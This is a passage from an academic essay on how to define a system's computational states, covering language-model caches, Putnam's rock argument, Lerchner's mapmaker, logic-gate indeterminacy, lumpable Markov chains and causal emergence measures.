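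Programs that run language models usually store these vectors in a key-value cache. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) explains that the cache comes from the text so far, is separate from the learned weights and grows with each token. In a 12-layer model whose keys and values contain 768 numbers each, a prompt of 1,000 tokens fills the cache with about 18.4 million numbers, while an activation vector at one position might have only 768. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) proves that the cache is an exact internal state, meaning that the present cache and the next token determine the next cache.

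This is compatible with the theorem that a single vector at the last token is enough to identify the entire prompt. A causal-role definition is about effects, and the final layer's vector has almost no effect on the future, even though it contains complete information about the past. Later positions never use that vector. They use keys and values that each layer computed from its own input. Once the model has chosen its next token, overwriting the cached keys and values could change everything that follows, but overwriting the final vector would change nothing.

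### Does anything persist between tokens?

Some researchers deny that a language model has a persisting internal state. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) compare the model to a person who must solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval the person can read the board and add one word. They argue that, likewise, only the tokens carry information from one step of the model to the next. The cache saves time but contains nothing that the model couldn't recompute from the tokens.

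They are right about the information, but this doesn't show that there is no state. Anyone who knows the starting state and the inputs of the two-digit machine can recompute x and y, yet the machine still has a state. The same holds for every deterministic machine. The whiteboard comparison also omits the intermediate results behind the earlier words, which the model can access at each step along with the words themselves.

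Whether the state physically persists depends on the program that runs the model. One program might keep the cache, while another discards it and recomputes everything at each step. Both give the same outputs, apart from rounding errors. But if a researcher changes one stored value after the hundredth token, the change can affect every later token in the first program, while in the second it disappears at the next step. Levy and colleagues' description therefore fits the second program better than the first. In *KV-Fold* (2026), the cache even serves as a recurrent state that the model carries from one chunk of a long text to the next.

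A transformer has no variable that it can keep overwriting. Its old keys and values stay fixed, and *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) explains why this makes it hard to track something that changes. To update a value, the model has to combine it with a new token. Signals only move up through the layers, so the result lies in a deeper layer than the old value. After enough updates, the model runs out of layers. Some tasks let it combine many updates into one, and it can also write the value as a token, which it then processes from the first layer. Otherwise, a transformer reading a text is more like the unfolded machine than the one with two registers.

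Mozer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a guessing game. A user asked a version of Gemini 3 to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to say whether it was higher or lower than each guess. The model answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70, which no number satisfies. The tokens determine the cache, so two runs with the same text are in the same state, and the model can't be holding a different randomly chosen number in each. To do that, it would have to write the number down. In another game the model wrote 42 in its reasoning but still answered "lower" when the user guessed 42, which shows that a number can be available in the state without having the effect it should.

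Allowing internal interventions also adds states that no text can produce. In activation steering, a researcher adds a chosen vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that the resulting activations almost surely don't match those of any prompt. Prompts can produce only countably many points in a continuous activation space, and a steered activation almost always falls between them. The theorem is only about exact activations, so a prompt might still make the model produce the same words.

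### Where the system ends

Choosing readouts also means choosing where the system ends. In *Some thoughts about natural computation and interactions*, Shai worried that drawing a box around the brain was arbitrary, since we could also draw it around a single neuron or the brain plus a calculator. For a language model, the box might contain one neuron, a layer, the whole model, or the model together with its text and tools.

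Suppose a neuron outputs 0 whenever its total input is negative. If we define the system as that neuron alone, total inputs of −1 and −3 put it in the same state. If the system is the whole layer, the difference may survive, because the residual stream can carry it past the neuron. If the system is the whole model, it outputs a set of probabilities, and almost no two prompts put it in the same state. If the system also includes a program that always picks the most probable token, it outputs text, and two prompts can put it in the same state even if the model's probabilities always differ slightly between them.

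Adding tools can merge some states and separate others. For example, a model might store one digit. When a user asks for a price, the model requests file A if the digit is 0 and file B if it is 1. A tool then opens the file and shows the user the number in it. Neither the digit nor the files ever change.

| Stored digit | Number in file A | Number in file B | Model's request | Number the user sees |
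|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | A | 7 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | B | 7 |
| 0 | 9 | 7 | A | 9 |

If the box contains only the model and the readout is the model's request, the first row is the same state as the third but not the second. If the box also contains the tool and the files, and the readout is the number the user sees, the first row is the same state as the second but not the third.

Kanai and Ma require a system to include whatever the structure under study depends on, so the body or the environment belongs inside the box if a theory gives it an essential role. They don't supply a rule for drawing the box, however. For the model in the table, the choice depends on what we want to explain. We should draw the box around the model to find out how it selects a file, but we have to include the tool and the files to find out which situations lead the user to see the wrong price.

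## Whether the definition needs an observer

Before anyone can apply future-equivalence, they have to choose where the system ends, which readouts count and which interventions to allow. Some critics think that choices like these make every computation observer-relative. Their case has four premises:

1. Physical processes are continuous and contain no ready-made symbols.
2. A computation consists of changes from one symbol to another.
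3. We can divide the same physical process into symbols in more than one way.
4. Nothing in the physics makes one of these divisions the right one.

If all four are true, what a system computes depends on who is describing it.

### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam gave the most extreme argument for the last two premises. His machine tables had been the basis of early functionalism, but an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) offers a proof that every ordinary open system, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect.

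Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the proof. Suppose that the automaton has no inputs and alternates between states A and B, and that we watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Putnam assumes that the rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation from outside keeps changing it. So the physical states it passes through in the first minute, s₁, don't overlap with those of the second minute, s₂, and so on up to s₇. We now define

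a = s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇

b = s₂ or s₄ or s₆

Over the seven minutes, the rock goes through the states a, b, a, b, a, b, a, which match the automaton's A, B, A, B, A, B, A. We could match the rock to any other automaton without inputs in the same way, so if implementing the right automaton were enough to have a mind, rocks would have minds.

The main problem with Putnam's mapping is that it matches only one run. Under the automaton's rule, B follows whenever the machine is in A, however it got there. If conditions around the rock had been slightly different at 12:03, the rock might have left all seven groups, and the mapping doesn't cover that case. Many automata also have states that they never enter on a given run, and the mapping assigns no physical states to those. Some people object instead that a and b are unnatural groupings, but Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line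 between natural and unnatural states.

Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002) answered with the weaker claim that, over a finite period, every open system implements an automaton's *trace*, the series of states the automaton passes through on one run. Chalmers had already granted roughly this much. They disagree about whether a trace is enough, which is hard to settle for consciousness. For example, Maudlin asked in 1989 whether blocking a currently idle connection could change what someone is experiencing now. The question is easier for computational states, because blocking the connection changes the computational state if it changes what the system would do under some allowed input.

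Chalmers found that even if we require the right counterfactuals, Putnam's result that a rock implements every automaton without inputs still holds if the rock contains a clock and a dial. The clock steps through its states whatever happens around it, and the dial stays wherever someone sets it. A mark on the rock would do as a dial. We match one dial setting to the run that starts from state A, then another to a run that starts from a state we haven't covered yet, and so on until we have covered every state. Every transition is then reliable. Chalmers concluded that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, since each state has only one possible successor.

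To implement an automaton with inputs, a system must move to the right next state for every possible input. A clock can't do this, but a system that records all its inputs can. Chalmers shows that if such a system also has a dial and gives the right outputs, it implements every automaton with those outputs. For example, two machines might both always output 0, but one does nothing else while the other first works out whether its input is prime. If we add an input record and a dial to the simple machine, it implements the prime tester by this standard.

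Future-equivalence avoids this result. If the output is the only readout, both machines have the same one-state quotient, so we no longer have to say that the simple machine tests for primes, but we also can't say that the other machine does.

Putnam's trick can also be repeated through the choice of readout. Suppose a device prints each 0 or 1 it receives on a paper tape and does nothing else. If any function of the tape can be the readout, we can choose "whether the number of 1s is even", and the quotient is the two-state parity machine. If we choose "whether the tape is a multiple of 3 in binary", the quotient is the three-state remainder machine. In general, for any behaviour B, we can use the readout that assigns B(u) to the tape u, and the quotient will be the smallest machine with that behaviour. But the device only records its input, so whoever evaluates the readout has to compute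 B. A definition based on future-equivalence therefore needs some limit on readouts, such as Kanai and Ma's requirement that they belong to the system's own physical organisation.

### Requiring separate parts

Chalmers finally proposed giving the automaton's states an internal structure. In a combinatorial state automaton, each state is a list of components, and a rule determines each component's next value from the components' current values and the input. A physical system implements the automaton only if each component has its own region of the system and every combination of values leads to the next values the rules specify.

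These conditions are much harder to fake, because an input record would satisfy them only if every component kept a copy of every other component at every step. With three components, each would triple in length at every step and after 100 steps would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length, which is too long for any realistic system.

Chalmers left two problems open. The ever-growing system is still logically possible, and the account wrongly counts it as an implementation. He suggested requiring a single uniform mechanism behind each transition, but didn't work out how to define one. The account also wrongly excludes computers with virtual memory, because they move a value to wherever there is free space, so the value has no region of its own.

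Interpretability researchers face the same difficulty when they decide which functions of a network's activations can count as variables. Suppose a network stores one variable as the sum of two activations, x₁ + x₂, and another as their difference, x₁ − x₂. Neither variable has a unit to itself, but a researcher can change one without changing the other. For example, adding 1 to both activations raises the sum by 2 and leaves the difference unchanged. A rule that each component must have its own region would miss both variables. But Chalmers shows that if any function of the total state can count as a component, requiring a system to have components adds no constraint.

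Putnam's theorem doesn't hold under a strict enough account of implementation, but one system can still implement several automata under that account. Chalmers accepts that computational descriptions are observer-relative in this weak sense, since an observer can choose which automaton to describe.

In *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, Wolpert and Korbel (2025) sketch a proof that some systems can be read as performing infinitely many computations. It uses a universal machine, which takes a program and some data and produces whatever that program would produce from the data. If we look only at the starting states that contain one particular program, and treat the rest of the input as data, the system counts as a machine for that program. There is one such reading for each of infinitely many programs. The sketch matches only the beginning and end of each computation, though Wolpert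 and Korbel say they could extend it to the steps in between. But each reading is a fact about what the system does from certain starting states. A rock would not support these readings unless it were organised as a universal machine.

### Lerchner's mapmaker

John Searle made a more general claim than Putnam's, that syntax (symbols and the rules for manipulating them) is not intrinsic to physics. His example was a wall that, under the right interpretation, is running the word processor WordStar. Chalmers replies that the wall almost certainly lacks the necessary transitions. This is a good answer to the example, but Searle's claim doesn't depend on it. A computer that really is running WordStar contains only voltages, and a critic can still ask what makes a particular voltage count as a 1.

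In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind develops this point into an argument against conscious software. He argues that computation requires a "mapmaker", an experiencing agent who divides continuous physics into a finite set of meaningful symbols. He concludes that computation can't produce consciousness, because the mapmaker must already be conscious.

Lerchner distinguishes two processes. In discretisation, a system settles into stable physical states, as when a transistor holds at 5 volts. In alphabetisation, the mapmaker assigns such states to a fixed set of symbols, such as 0 and 1. When a voltage rises from 2.0 to 2.1, the physical state changes but the computation does not, because the mapmaker assigns both voltages to the same symbol. Lerchner says this applies to neural networks too. The hardware stores each activation as a floating-point number,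 which is a symbol from a finite alphabet, even though people describe activations as continuous.

Lerchner thinks physics can't settle the choice of symbols. For example, a device might step through a fixed series of voltages that is a melody under one key, but the same melody backwards, a stream of share prices, or noise under others. This would be a problem for future-equivalence too, because Lerchner holds that as soon as someone identifies a physical state as a "readout" or a "hidden state", a mapmaker has already alphabetised it.

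However, only three of the four readings of the device (the melody, its reversal and the share prices) give different meanings to the same series of states. Lerchner says we would get the fourth, noise, by defining the symbols at a different granularity, which changes the states themselves.

### Which choices can turn out to be wrong?

The two researchers who proposed the quotient base their reply on a distinction of this kind. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, separate three kinds of choice:

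- **Labels:** what to call a state, or what to take it to mean.
- **Partition and interventions:** where the system ends, which variables describe it, and which changes to consider.
- **Grain:** how finely to divide the states, given those variables and interventions.

They argue that only labels are arbitrary. The device will do the same things whether we call its voltages notes or prices, so no experiment could show that either label was wrong. But a partition can be wrong, because it makes predictions. They think the system's own transitions can settle the grain once the partition and interventions are in place, though we would still have to choose the measure.

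If we swap the words "lit" and "dark" for the lamp that lights up on every third press, we can still translate every prediction about it without losing anything. But if we merge its two dark states, we predict that the next press has the same result in both, which is false no matter who merges them.

Ma and Kanai turn this into a test of whether a property belongs to the system itself. The property must stay the same under any renaming that leaves the transitions and the effects of interventions unchanged. In a Hopfield network, for example, units act on one another until the network settles into one of several stored patterns. If we renumber the units and rearrange the weights to match, the network still stores the same patterns under new names.

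Ma and Kanai also consider that someone like Lerchner might reply that fixing a set of interventions already fixes an alphabet. An experimenter who allows two inputs, 0 and 1, has decided in advance to count 2.0 and 2.1 volts as the same input. They answer that a set of interventions, unlike a set of labels, can yield predictions that turn out to be wrong.

This answer is strong for inputs, because we can use future-equivalence to check the experimenter's alphabet against the machine's responses. We start by treating every voltage as a separate input. If 2.0 and 2.1 volts lead to equivalent states from every starting point, the experimenter was right to group them as one input; otherwise, the alphabet should have kept them separate.

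We can't derive the readouts in the same way. If the readout is the exact output voltage, 4.99 and 5.01 volts count as different outputs, so very few states will merge. Someone has to decide which differences in the output matter.

The answer is also weaker for interventions inside the system. One example is the earlier device that stores a digit but displays it only when an internal switch is on. If our interventions never include turning on the switch, the two stored digits count as one state, and all our predictions about those interventions come true. Our choice of interventions would be too narrow to reveal the digit, though not false. We would need an intervention from outside the set to find out what we had missed.

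Ma and Kanai concede that their result is conditional on "empirically disciplined" choices of partition and interventions, and they don't claim that a system makes these choices for itself. They also accept that data don't determine a single partition. In consciousness research, they expect theories to compete. For example, theories disagree about which brain regions carry the structure that matters for consciousness, and experiments that intervene on those regions can count against some of the theories. Scientists choose variables this way in other fields too, so this is hardly a weakness specific to computation. But ruling out some partitions doesn't establish that only one is correct.

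### One device, two gates

Labels can make a difference even when everyone agrees about the partition, the interventions and what the device would do with every input. In *Rejecting the Received View*, Dewhurst discusses the philosopher Mark Sprevak's example of a device that outputs 5 volts when both inputs are 5 volts and 0 volts otherwise.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Reading with 5 V as 1 | Reading with 0 V as 1 |
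|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Suppose a circuit outputs 5 volts when both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. It is an AND gate (which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1) if 5 volts stands for 1, and an OR gate (which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1) if 0 volts stands for 1. We can't use counterfactuals to tell which gate it is, because both readings match the circuit's output for every possible input.

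If we treat the two input voltages together as the device's state and the output voltage as the readout, future-equivalence puts the first three rows in one class and the last row in another. As with the half adder, swapping the labels leaves the classes unchanged, so the classes don't determine whether the device is an AND gate or an OR gate.

The classes do rule out many gates. Of the 16 possible gates with two binary inputs and one binary output, eight divide the rows three to one, including AND and OR. Six divide them two to two, including the "exclusive or" gate, and two give the same output for every row. Even if we chose the labels separately for each wire, we could not turn this device into an "exclusive or" gate.

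According to Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account of computation, this structure is all there is to the device's computation. He defines computation as the processing of digits, and two voltages are the same digit if the mechanism handles them the same way. The digits don't have to stand for anything. In *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024) quote Piccinini as saying that "relabeling state types is a purely observer-dependent maneuver" that doesn't change how the system works or what it can do.

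Dewhurst defends this view and accepts its odd consequences. Whether the device computes AND or OR is "completely indeterminate from the perspective of computation alone". A chess computer and a program that predicts share prices would perform the same computation if they processed their digits in the same way. Two machines that both add might perform different computations because they are organised differently inside.

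Sprevak drew the opposite conclusion, that a system's computational states must represent something. On this semantic account, the device is an AND gate if 5 volts represents 1. The account also explains why people say the half adder and the marble machine both add, since their inputs and outputs represent the same numbers.

The semantic account fits ordinary speech better, since people who buy a calculator want one that adds. But Dewhurst objects that it makes computation depend on an observer again. Suppose a vending machine designed for American quarters also accepts a Panamanian coin of the same size, shape and weight, and either coin switches on the same internal state. Which coin that state represents depends on facts outside the machine, such as which country it is in, and Dewhurst thinks it ultimately depends on an observer. Sprevak wanted a minimal kind of representation that needs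 no cognitive agent. A theory that explained this kind of representation could make the difference between AND and OR objective.

The two sides agree on how the device works but disagree on whether "computation" should refer only to its structure or also to what that structure represents.

### Three voltages

Fresco and colleagues describe another circuit, taken from the philosopher Oron Shagrir, that poses a problem for the mechanistic account before anyone has assigned a meaning to its states. It uses three voltage ranges: low (1–2 volts), medium (3–4 volts) and high (5–6 volts). The table shows its output for each pair of inputs.

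| | Second input low | Second input medium | Second input high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First input low** | low | medium | medium |
| **First input medium** | medium | medium | medium |
| **First input high** | medium | medium | high |

If we group medium with high, the output is in the lower group only when both inputs are. With the lower group as 0 and the upper group as 1, that is an OR gate. If we group medium with low instead, the output is in the upper group only when both inputs are, so the circuit is an AND gate. This time the labels stay the same and only the grouping changes. Fresco and colleagues therefore distinguish indeterminacy that comes from how we group the physical states from indeterminacy that comes from how we interpret them.

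We can use the circuit to test Ma and Kanai's claim that a wrong partition makes false predictions. The remaining way to form two groups is to put low with high and leave medium by itself. This partition fails because two low inputs give a low output, but a low and a high input give a medium one, so knowing that both inputs are in the low-high group doesn't determine which group the output is in. The circuit's behaviour therefore rules out this grouping, but the other two groupings and the original description with three values all yield only true predictions.

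We can use future-equivalence to choose between the remaining candidates, but only after we pick a readout. In the example, the circuit controls a robotic arm. A low output leaves the arm between 0 and 45 degrees, which counts as not moving. A medium output moves it to between 45 and 90 degrees, and a high output moves it further. Two ranges of the first input are equivalent if swapping one for the other never changes the readout, whatever the second input is.

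| Readout | Input ranges that merge | Resulting function |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the three positions the arm is in | none | three-valued |
| Whether the arm is past 45 degrees | medium and high | OR |
| Whether the arm is past 90 degrees | low and medium | AND |

Piccinini would choose the three-valued function because it uses every distinction the circuit can make. He calls this the system's maximal task. Fresco and colleagues question whether systems always perform their maximal task, since an engineer could use a three-valued circuit where a two-valued one would do, even if that is wasteful. Piccinini also allows a system's surroundings to help determine what it computes, but only as far as its sensors and effectors. This doesn't settle which function the circuit computes, because the circuit's voltages and the arm's movements are the same under all three descriptions.

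Shagrir uses the circuit to argue for the semantic account, on which the right grouping depends on what the voltages represent. Fresco and colleagues propose looking at what the circuit is for in its wider surroundings, without appealing to representation. They call this its teleofunction and compare it to that of a heart's beating, which serves to pump blood and so supply cells with oxygen. If the arm's job were to press a button at 50 degrees, for example, the distinction between medium and high would not affect it.

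The three-valued table alone doesn't determine which readout to use, but both answers give us a reason to prefer one. Whether those answers avoid an observer depends on what gives the circuit its content or purpose. An engineer's intentions would bring in someone outside the circuit, while a biological function might not.

### A choice of interface is not a choice of answer

In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) think that such cases support Lerchner even against mechanistic accounts of computation. They agree that a good computational model has to track a mechanism's causal structure, but they say this only makes it a well-drawn map, and that the physical facts alone don't determine where the system ends or how to divide its states. They also argue that two different physical systems performing the same computation share an abstract type, and that a mapmaker still has to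 identify which systems belong to it.

Someone has to choose the boundary, inputs, readouts and interventions before we can say whether two states are the same. The answer is relative to those choices, but once they are made, it doesn't depend on who asks. Speed works the same way. A passenger walking through a moving train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground. Someone has to decide which speed to report, but neither speed depends on who measures it. As Kanai and Ma put it, a theorist can choose the interface but can't freely assign the classes that result.

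The same reply works for abstract types. Someone has to introduce the category "machine with the same quotient as the parity machine", but whether a particular machine belongs to it depends on what that machine would do.

Defining computational states by their future effects removes the need for a reader inside the head, because two firing patterns in a brain can have the same effects on its muscles without anyone interpreting them. Bishop and Nasuto also want an organisation that makes a system's states significant to the system itself, which they trace to metabolism. Future-equivalence doesn't provide this, but a state can meet the definition without it.

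Even a neural network's activations, which we have been treating as physical states, are a description of the hardware, as Lerchner's point about floating-point numbers implies. Ma and Kanai reply that although the number format is a convention, the voltages and switching in the chip are not. The chip's circuits respond to a range of voltages as the same bit, whatever we call it. Researchers can therefore start from activations without having invented the distinctions between them.

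Suppose two researchers study the same network and agree to compare its next-token probabilities, to a stated precision, after the same set of interventions. If they disagree about whether two activation vectors are equivalent, at least one of them has made a mistake, and they can find it by running the network again. If they agree about the vectors but one calls the state "dog" and the other calls it "borzoi", repeating the comparisons won't resolve the disagreement. If one of them had compared only the most probable token, they could have reached different verdicts about the same vectors and both been right.

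## How fine the states should be

We have to choose how precisely to compare the effects of two activation vectors. A language model's next-token probabilities vary smoothly with its activations, so changing one activation by 0.001 nearly always changes some probability a little. If we required the probabilities to match exactly, almost every vector would be its own computational state, and a description of the network in terms of these states would be about as complicated as the network itself.

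Instead, we can measure how far apart two futures are and ignore small differences. Write P(x, w) for the model's next-token probabilities when it starts in state x and then receives the text w, and let d be some measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. We can then define two distances between states:

L(x, y) = the largest value of d(P(x, w), P(y, w)) over all allowed texts w

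A(x, y) = the average value of d(P(x, w), P(y, w)), with each text w weighted by how often it occurs

Exact future-equivalence means L is zero. For anything looser, how fine the states should be depends on the measure d, how far ahead we look and how we weight the texts.

### What the distance depends on

One common measure, total variation, is the largest difference between the two states' probabilities for any set of tokens. Another, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average number of extra bits we would need to encode tokens from one state with a code designed for the other. The table compares these measures for two pairs of states. In each pair, the states differ in the probability of one token, and the other tokens keep their relative proportions.

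| Probability in state x | Probability in state y | Total variation | KL divergence of y from x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.005 bits |
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 bits |

The first pair is further apart by total variation, but the second is further apart by KL divergence, which is very sensitive to a nearly impossible token becoming possible. The choice of measure therefore determines which pair a tolerance could merge while keeping the other separate.

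A coarse readout can hide differences that a fine one reveals. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), removing a random direction from a model's activations at all 80 layers changed the text of 86 out of 100 completions, but changed the behaviour being studied in only four. Comparing the activation vectors themselves doesn't avoid the choice of readout, because equally large changes to a vector can have very different effects. According to *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), rotating one component of the residual stream disrupts a model's output far more than shrinking it does.

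Looking further ahead can also make two states seem less alike. Suppose a machine never leaves the state it starts in, and at each step it prints a 1 with probability 0.50 in state x and 0.54 in state y. The total variation distance between the two output distributions is 0.04 for any single symbol, about 0.31 for strings of 100 symbols, and about 0.79 for strings of 1,000.

In a language model, small differences might also grow from one token to the next. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the growth of an early error δ over K generated tokens as roughly

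δ exp(ΛK),

where Λ is the average growth rate, called a Lyapunov exponent. With a rate of 0.1 per token, for example, a difference of 0.001 would grow to about 0.15 after 50 tokens. *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports signs of deterministic chaos in the internal dynamics of language models, but *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, which appeared four months later, still describes the exponent for generated text as unmeasured.

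The difference between two states can also shrink within a single pass through the layers. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that the effect of adding a vector to the residual stream shrank exponentially over the later layers. Two states that look more alike after a few layers could therefore still diverge over the next few hundred tokens.

The weighting of texts matters most when two states differ only on rare inputs. Suppose two states behave identically unless the user types a particular password, which makes the model reveal a secret in one state and refuse in the other. The average distance A is almost zero because hardly any text contains the password, but the largest distance L is close to its maximum. In a less artificial case, *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) gave models two copies of a sentence, disturbed the activations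 of one copy and tested whether the models could identify the disturbed copy. A question about the disturbance could separate two states that ordinary text would barely distinguish.

### Why "close enough" doesn't give classes

Choosing a distance and a tolerance isn't enough to sort states into classes. Suppose three states assign probabilities of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58 to the same token, and we treat states as the same if these probabilities differ by at most 0.05. The first matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first and third differ by 0.08. If we put matching states in the same class, all three end up together. With enough states in between, 25 steps of 0.04 would connect a probability of 0 to a probability of 1, and a single class would contain states with opposite predictions.

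We could instead divide the range into fixed intervals, such as 0.50 to 0.55 and 0.55 to 0.60. This puts each value in exactly one class, but it separates 0.549 from 0.551 while merging 0.549 with 0.50. Any other choice of boundaries would have the same problem at different values.

Fixed intervals can also leave a class without a definite successor, as with the lamp's merged dark states. If the distance L covers texts of every length, the same input can't move two states further apart, because the comparison already includes every text that could follow. But the input can still move them to different sides of a boundary, for example from 0.51 and 0.54, which share an interval, to 0.54 and 0.57, which don't.

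### Groupings that predict their own future

We can rule out many groupings by requiring each class to have well-defined successors. For a system that involves chance, the relevant condition is lumpability. Consider a Markov chain, a system whose present state fixes the probabilities of its next state. If we divide the states into blocks, the grouping is lumpable when any two states x and y in the same block satisfy

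P(next state is in B | x) = P(next state is in B | y) for every block B.

We can then predict the next block from the present block alone. For instance, in a chain with states a, b and c, we can merge a and b if c is equally likely to follow either.

*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule may move to the other chamber. With 40 molecules there are about 1.1 trillion states, because each molecule can be in either chamber. But the probability that the left chamber loses a molecule depends only on how many it contains, so we can merge all the states with the same count, which leaves 41.

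In a deterministic machine, classes of future-equivalent internal states always have definite successors, but when chance is involved they may not. Suppose a device stays blank for two steps and then shows heads or tails. In state x it flips a coin at once and hides the result for a step, while in state y it waits a step before flipping. Both states give the same probabilities for everything the device will show, so they are future-equivalent. After one step, however, a device that started in x has stored a result, and one that started in y has not. These successors are not future-equivalent, so the class containing x and y has no single set of transition probabilities.

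*Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) notes this problem and gives a fix for finite systems. The fix uses the splitting procedure for deterministic machines, but splits a group whenever its states differ in their probability of moving into another group. In the device, this separates x from y.

*From monoliths to modules* (2025) gives similar conditions for networks of systems with inputs and outputs. *Edge-based mean-field approximation of dynamics on networks via approximate lumping* (2026) uses the term "approximate lumpings" for groupings that only nearly satisfy the condition. To use one, we again have to decide how much error to accept.

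Rosas and colleagues use lumpability to say when a system has something like software. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the new value of c depends on the values of a and b but not on the details of the transistors. They call a coarse description causally closed when it is independent of the fine details in this way, and they prove that this holds exactly when knowing those details would not improve any forecast of the coarse description's future.

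A coarse description is *computationally* closed when we can obtain its causal states by merging those of the finer description. If the coarse description depends only on the system's present state, causal closure implies computational closure. The reverse doesn't hold, as Rosas and colleagues show with a chain of four states in which we see only a letter.

| Present state | Letter now | Next state (equal probabilities) | Next letter |
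|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 or 2 | A |
| 2 | A | 3 or 4 | B |
| 3 | B | 1 or 2 | A |
| 4 | B | 3 or 4 | B |

If the chain is equally likely to start in any state, the letters look like fair coin flips. They have one causal state, which we can get by merging all the causal states of the chain, so the description is computationally closed. But someone who knew the chain's current state could predict the next letter with certainty, so the description isn't causally closed. A researcher who recorded only the letters would see noise and miss the rule that produces the letters.

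Closure can hold at more than one level of detail. Suppose someone walks at random around a network of 80 nodes, which form two communities of 10 and three of 20, with strong links inside each community and weak links between them. We can predict the walker's next community from the present one without knowing which node the walker is on. We can also predict the size of the next community from the size of the present one without knowing which community it is. Both descriptions are causally closed. So are the full description, which lists every node separately, and the least informative one, which puts every state into a single class.

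Rosas and colleagues find a closed description of a neural network too. In a large Hopfield network, the current activity's similarity to each stored pattern is enough to predict its similarity to each at the next step, so we can follow the recall of a memory without tracking each neuron. The method would be much harder to apply to a language model, because the theory assumes discrete states and unchanging statistics. The researchers also acknowledge that causal states are difficult to estimate in large systems.

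### Scoring the grain by effective information

Some researchers want a score that picks out one of the possible grains. In 2013 Erik Hoel and colleagues began using effective information for this, a measure that goes back to a 2001 paper by Giulio Tononi. As Hoel (2016) explains in *When the map is better than the territory*, it measures how much an intervention on the present state tells us about the next state. We set the system to each of its n states equally often and average the resulting probabilities for the next state. Then we calculate how far each state's own effects are from that average:

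EI = (1/n) Σᵢ KL(effects of setting the system to state i, average effects)

For example, take a chain with four states. The first three move to any of those three with equal probability, and the fourth always stays where it is. If we intervene on all four equally often, each is the next state a quarter of the time. Setting the system to one of the first three reduces the possible next states from four to three, which gives log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. Setting it to the fourth leaves one possibility and gives 2 bits. The effective information is therefore

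(3 × 0.415 + 2) / 4 ≈ 0.81 bits.

Merging the first three states gives a two-state chain in which each state always leads to itself, and the effective information rises to 1 bit. Hoel calls such a rise *causal emergence*. The fine description had more states, but choosing between the first three made no difference to what followed. Merging all four states is also lumpable but gives 0 bits, so effective information can distinguish between groupings that are both lumpable.

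Integrated information theory also selects a single grain, the one at which the system's integrated cause-effect structure is greatest. Ma and Kanai want a system's own dynamics to determine the grain. They cite both methods but accept that different criteria can select different grains in the same system.

### Where the uniform distribution comes from

The main objection to effective information is that its equal weights don't come from the system. Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, call this uniform distribution over interventions "extraneous". In the four-state chain, the gain from merging depends entirely on these weights. Equal weights give the fourth state a quarter of the interventions before merging and half after. If the fourth state gets half from the start and the first three split the rest equally, the fine description also scores 1 bit. In general, when the weights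 are matched this way, merging states can never increase the information, because the fine state already contains everything in the coarse one.

Maximising effective information can also merge states with different effects. Eberhardt and Lee give this example:

| Present state | Next state 1 | Next state 2 | Next state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

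Merging states 1 and 2 raises the effective information slightly, from 0.6787 to 0.6788 bits. But state 1 leads to state 3 twice as often as state 2 does, so the grouping isn't lumpable. The merged state has a 0.15 probability of leading to state 3, which is wrong for both original states. Eberhardt and Lee compare this with total cholesterol. If two kinds of cholesterol have opposite effects on the heart, the effect of raising the total depends on which kind we add.

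The grain that effective information favours can also change with the length of a time step. In another of their chains, the three states have next-state probabilities of (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 0). Over one step, merging the first two states raises the effective information from about 0.28 to 0.31 bits. Over two steps, the same merger lowers it from 0.0524 to 0.0488 bits, so the score favours keeping all three states. Because the first two states have the same chance of leading to the third, the grouping is lumpable and predicts correctly over any number of steps.

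An early reply, *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), compared more than a dozen measures of causal strength. All of them could give a higher value to a coarse description than to a fine one, and this result was "relatively invariant" to the choice of intervention distribution. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) replaced effective information with a score based on how sufficient and how necessary causes are for their effects. He shows that this score can find causal emergence without equal weights, but he still recommends them, because otherwise we would have to weight the positions of a light switch by how many arrangements of atoms realise each one.

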